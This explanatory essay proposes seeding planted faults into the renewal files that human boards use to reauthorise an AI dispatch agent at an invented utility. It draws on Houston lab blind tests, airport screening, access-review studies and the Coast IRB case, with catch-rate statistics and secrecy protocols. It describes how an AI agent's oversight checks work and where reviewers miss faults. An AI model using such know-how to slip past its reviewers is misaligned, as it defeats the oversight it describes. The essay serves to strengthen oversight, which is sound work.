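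The answer key can be wrong too. In Houston, staff accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs, but the staff had expected only cocaine. If a board refuses a seeded file for an unexpected reason, the regulator should investigate that reason before marking it wrong.

### Two ways to seed the utility's review

In this invented scheme, 20 utilities use similar agents, and each has its own board. At every renewal, the board also spends a day reading a shortened file from another utility and gives a second opinion on it. Together, the boards judge 80 of these extra files a year, and a quarter of them, about 20, contain a planted fault.

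A second opinion gives no agent any authority, so a board that misses a planted fault can't renew a faulty system. It also costs less than a full review. At $1,000 a day for each of four members, a utility would pay $16,000 a year. Based on the utility's earlier figures, the expense would be worthwhile if the results helped raise the board's catch rate by about eight percentage points, not counting the cost of the regulator's staff.

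The drawback is that serious faults would be more common in second opinions than in real renewals, and people catch common faults more often. Every two years or so, the regulator should therefore alter the board's own renewal file:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 | The regulator seals a copy of the true file and sends the board an altered version. |
| 73 | Board members sign a provisional decision, which has no legal effect. |
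| 73, an hour later | The regulator reveals the planted fault and gives the board the true file. |
| 75 | The board votes on the true file. |

The service that issues the agent's credentials must accept a signature only if it comes with a code computed from the true file, so a signature on the altered file can't renew the agent's authority. If the regulator forgets to reveal the test, that authority lapses on day 90. A provisional refusal has no effect either, so a planted fault can't stop a safe agent. If two days isn't enough time to review the restored records, the regulator should reveal the test earlier.

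Houston also keeps its fakes away from real investigations. It enters volunteers' fingerprints only in a local database, under false names, and checks new DNA profiles against an internal list so that test profiles don't enter the national database.

As few people as possible should know which files are seeded:

| Person | What they know |
|---|---|
| The regulator's test officer | Which files are seeded, and what is wrong with them |
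| A second official | The same details, in a sealed record made before the board receives the file |
| Anyone the board might call about the altered records | That the file is a test, but not what the fault is |
| The board, its opponent, the vendor and the operations manager | That tests happen and roughly how often |

Houston similarly warns the police officer whose name appears on a fake case, because an analyst may call with a question. If the utility's board or opponent wants to send out a crew because of a planted fault, the test officer should end the test so the crew isn't diverted from a real leak.

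### How many cases it takes

A board that catches 18 of 20 seeded cases has an observed catch rate of 90%, but its true rate could be quite different. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% interval:

[k/n + z²/2n ± z√((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here k is the number caught, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96.

| Seeded cases caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
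|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 51% to 100% |
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

The utility's board would see about one seeded second opinion a year, so it would take roughly 20 years to reach 20 cases, and its members would have changed many times by then. Pooling all 20 boards would produce 20 cases in one year, but the result would be an average, which can hide one weak board. If 19 boards catch 95% of faults and one catches 20%, their expected total is still about 18 of 20. The regulator should send more cases to any board that misses a seeded fault.

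Pooling also requires every utility to report its results. In 2016, GAO found that some American airports had not sent their threat image results to the national database, which limited what the security agency could learn from the data.

Another option is to test reviewers individually on parts of files. Each of the four members of the utility's review board could judge ten short sets of dispatch records a year, some with a planted fault. That would produce 40 results, though they would not be fully independent if everyone saw the same records. The test would measure only whether members notice faults, not whether the board refuses to renew because of them.

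The regulator needs the clean files to measure f, the rate at which boards refuse safe systems. If the boards refuse 18 of the 20 seeded files and 3 of the 60 clean ones, q is 90% and f is 5%. Before using this value of f, the regulator should check whether the three refused clean files had real faults that nobody had known about.

### What happens in staff access reviews

Many companies already practise a form of periodic reauthorisation in which managers receive lists of their staff's permissions to use computer systems and decide which to keep. In interviews, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov found that these access reviews suffer from their scale, technical complexity and frequency, as well as human error.

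Baumer and colleagues asked ten experts what share of permissions in medium and large organisations is unnecessary, and the average estimate was 22.8%. They also cite a case study in which an organisation's reviewers revoked only 1.2% of permissions. If the experts' estimate applied there, the reviewers caught at most about 5% of the unnecessary permissions, even if every revocation was correct. The estimate may be too high for that organisation, but if only 6% of its permissions were unnecessary, the reviewers would still have caught no more than 20% of them.

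People did much better in Baumer and colleagues' experiment, where 102 participants, mostly students of business computing and IT security, each reviewed 160 permissions in an imaginary marketing department. Half the permissions were unnecessary, and a one-page guide contained the information needed to identify them. The average results imply that participants revoked about three-quarters of the unnecessary permissions and just over a tenth of the necessary ones. They took an average of 22 minutes, or about eight seconds per decision.

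The participants had clear information, and faults were common. Managers in a large company often lack both advantages, as does a renewal board. The comparison can't show which advantage matters more, but it suggests that people can review permissions reasonably well under better conditions.

The experiment also tested whether the preselected answer on the form made a difference. Participants kept 58% of permissions when nothing was preselected, 59% when "accept" was, and 52% when "reject" was. The extra rejections did not improve the result. About 23% of the permissions kept by the "reject" group were unnecessary, compared with 21% for the group with no preselection. One participant accepted everything when "accept" was the default, and another rejected everything when "reject" was. Making lapse the default is therefore unlikely to make a careless board more accurate.

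### What to do after a bad result

The right response depends on why the board missed the fault. The members' written estimates and the record of which pages they opened can help the regulator find out:

| What the regulator finds | What the utility should do |
|---|---|
| Members read the relevant records but misunderstood them. | Retrain them with experienced dispatchers, then test them on new cases. |
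| One member repeatedly signs without reading. | Replace that member. |
| Members noticed the fault but renewed under pressure from operations. | Replace the members who gave in, and stop the operations manager from contacting the board. |
| Members ran out of time, and results improve when they have fewer files. | Shorten the files or spread out the work first. If that fails, lengthen the interval and reduce the agent's authority. |
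| The whole board misses an obvious fault, or its catch rate is clearly too low. | Suspend its power to renew. |

Retraining is the usual response to poor test results in aviation security. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose threat image scores fall below a set level. After covert tests in 2015, the US Secretary of Homeland Security ordered more training for all airport screeners and their supervisors, according to HSToday. But training is unlikely to help a review board that could understand the evidence but has no time to read it.

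The utility's water engineer, who reviews one agent four times a year, is unlikely to be overloaded. An AI specialist who serves on six boards is more likely to be. Assigning the specialist to fewer boards would help and, unlike reviewing each agent less often, would not leave faults undetected for longer.

The regulator should decide beforehand what counts as a clearly low catch rate. If it requires 80%, a result of 12 out of 20 is low enough to act on, because the whole confidence interval lies below 80%. A single miss on a difficult case doesn't justify action, since a board can miss one fault in five and still meet the standard.

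Suspending the board should not extend the agent's authorisation. In the utility's case, the regulator would draw a substitute board, which would review the most recent real renewal within 30 days. Until then, the agent could rank jobs but not send crews. If the substitute board couldn't finish by the existing expiry date, the authorisation would lapse.

The Coast IRB case shows that other boards can take over a closing board's work. After the fake study, the US Food and Drug Administration sent Coast a warning letter, and Coast stopped approving new studies. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports that Coast then decided to close and transfer about 300 active trials to other boards. However, this well-publicised test did not lead to thorough checks on other boards. In 2023, GAO reported that the health department oversaw about 2,300 review boards but inspected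 few of them, and that one of the department's agencies aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year.

### Distrust and learning to spot fakes

Reviewers may resent seeded cases, especially if they could lose their place over a mistake. The regulator should tell them about the tests before they join and explain every result afterwards. It should not rank individuals by their scores, because airport screeners needed about 100 projected threats each for even a rough comparison, and the utility's reviewers will never judge that many seeded files. The access logs are enough, however, to prove that a reviewer signed without opening the file.

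Houston encourages its analysts to spot the fakes it uses as tests. An analyst who correctly identifies one receives a coffee-shop gift card, and one who guesses wrong pays a dollar. Analysts have to explain what gave the test away, and staff use the explanation to improve the next one. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts unusually alert to tests, but they wanted people to report the fakes they found.

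The greater danger for a renewal board is that members dismiss a real fault as a test, so they should treat every fault as real until the regulator says otherwise. A member who suspects a test can send the regulator a sealed note but must continue the review. The regulator can then calculate the catch rate with and without the tests that members recognised. If boards caught 18 of 20 test faults but had recognised four of those 18 as tests, they caught 14 of the other 16, or 88%.

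Board members can also learn one test officer's habits, such as always hiding the fault in the oldest district. Another officer should occasionally build the files, using kinds of fault the board has not seen in earlier tests. If the catch rate then drops sharply on faults of similar difficulty, the earlier scores probably reflected familiarity with the tests.
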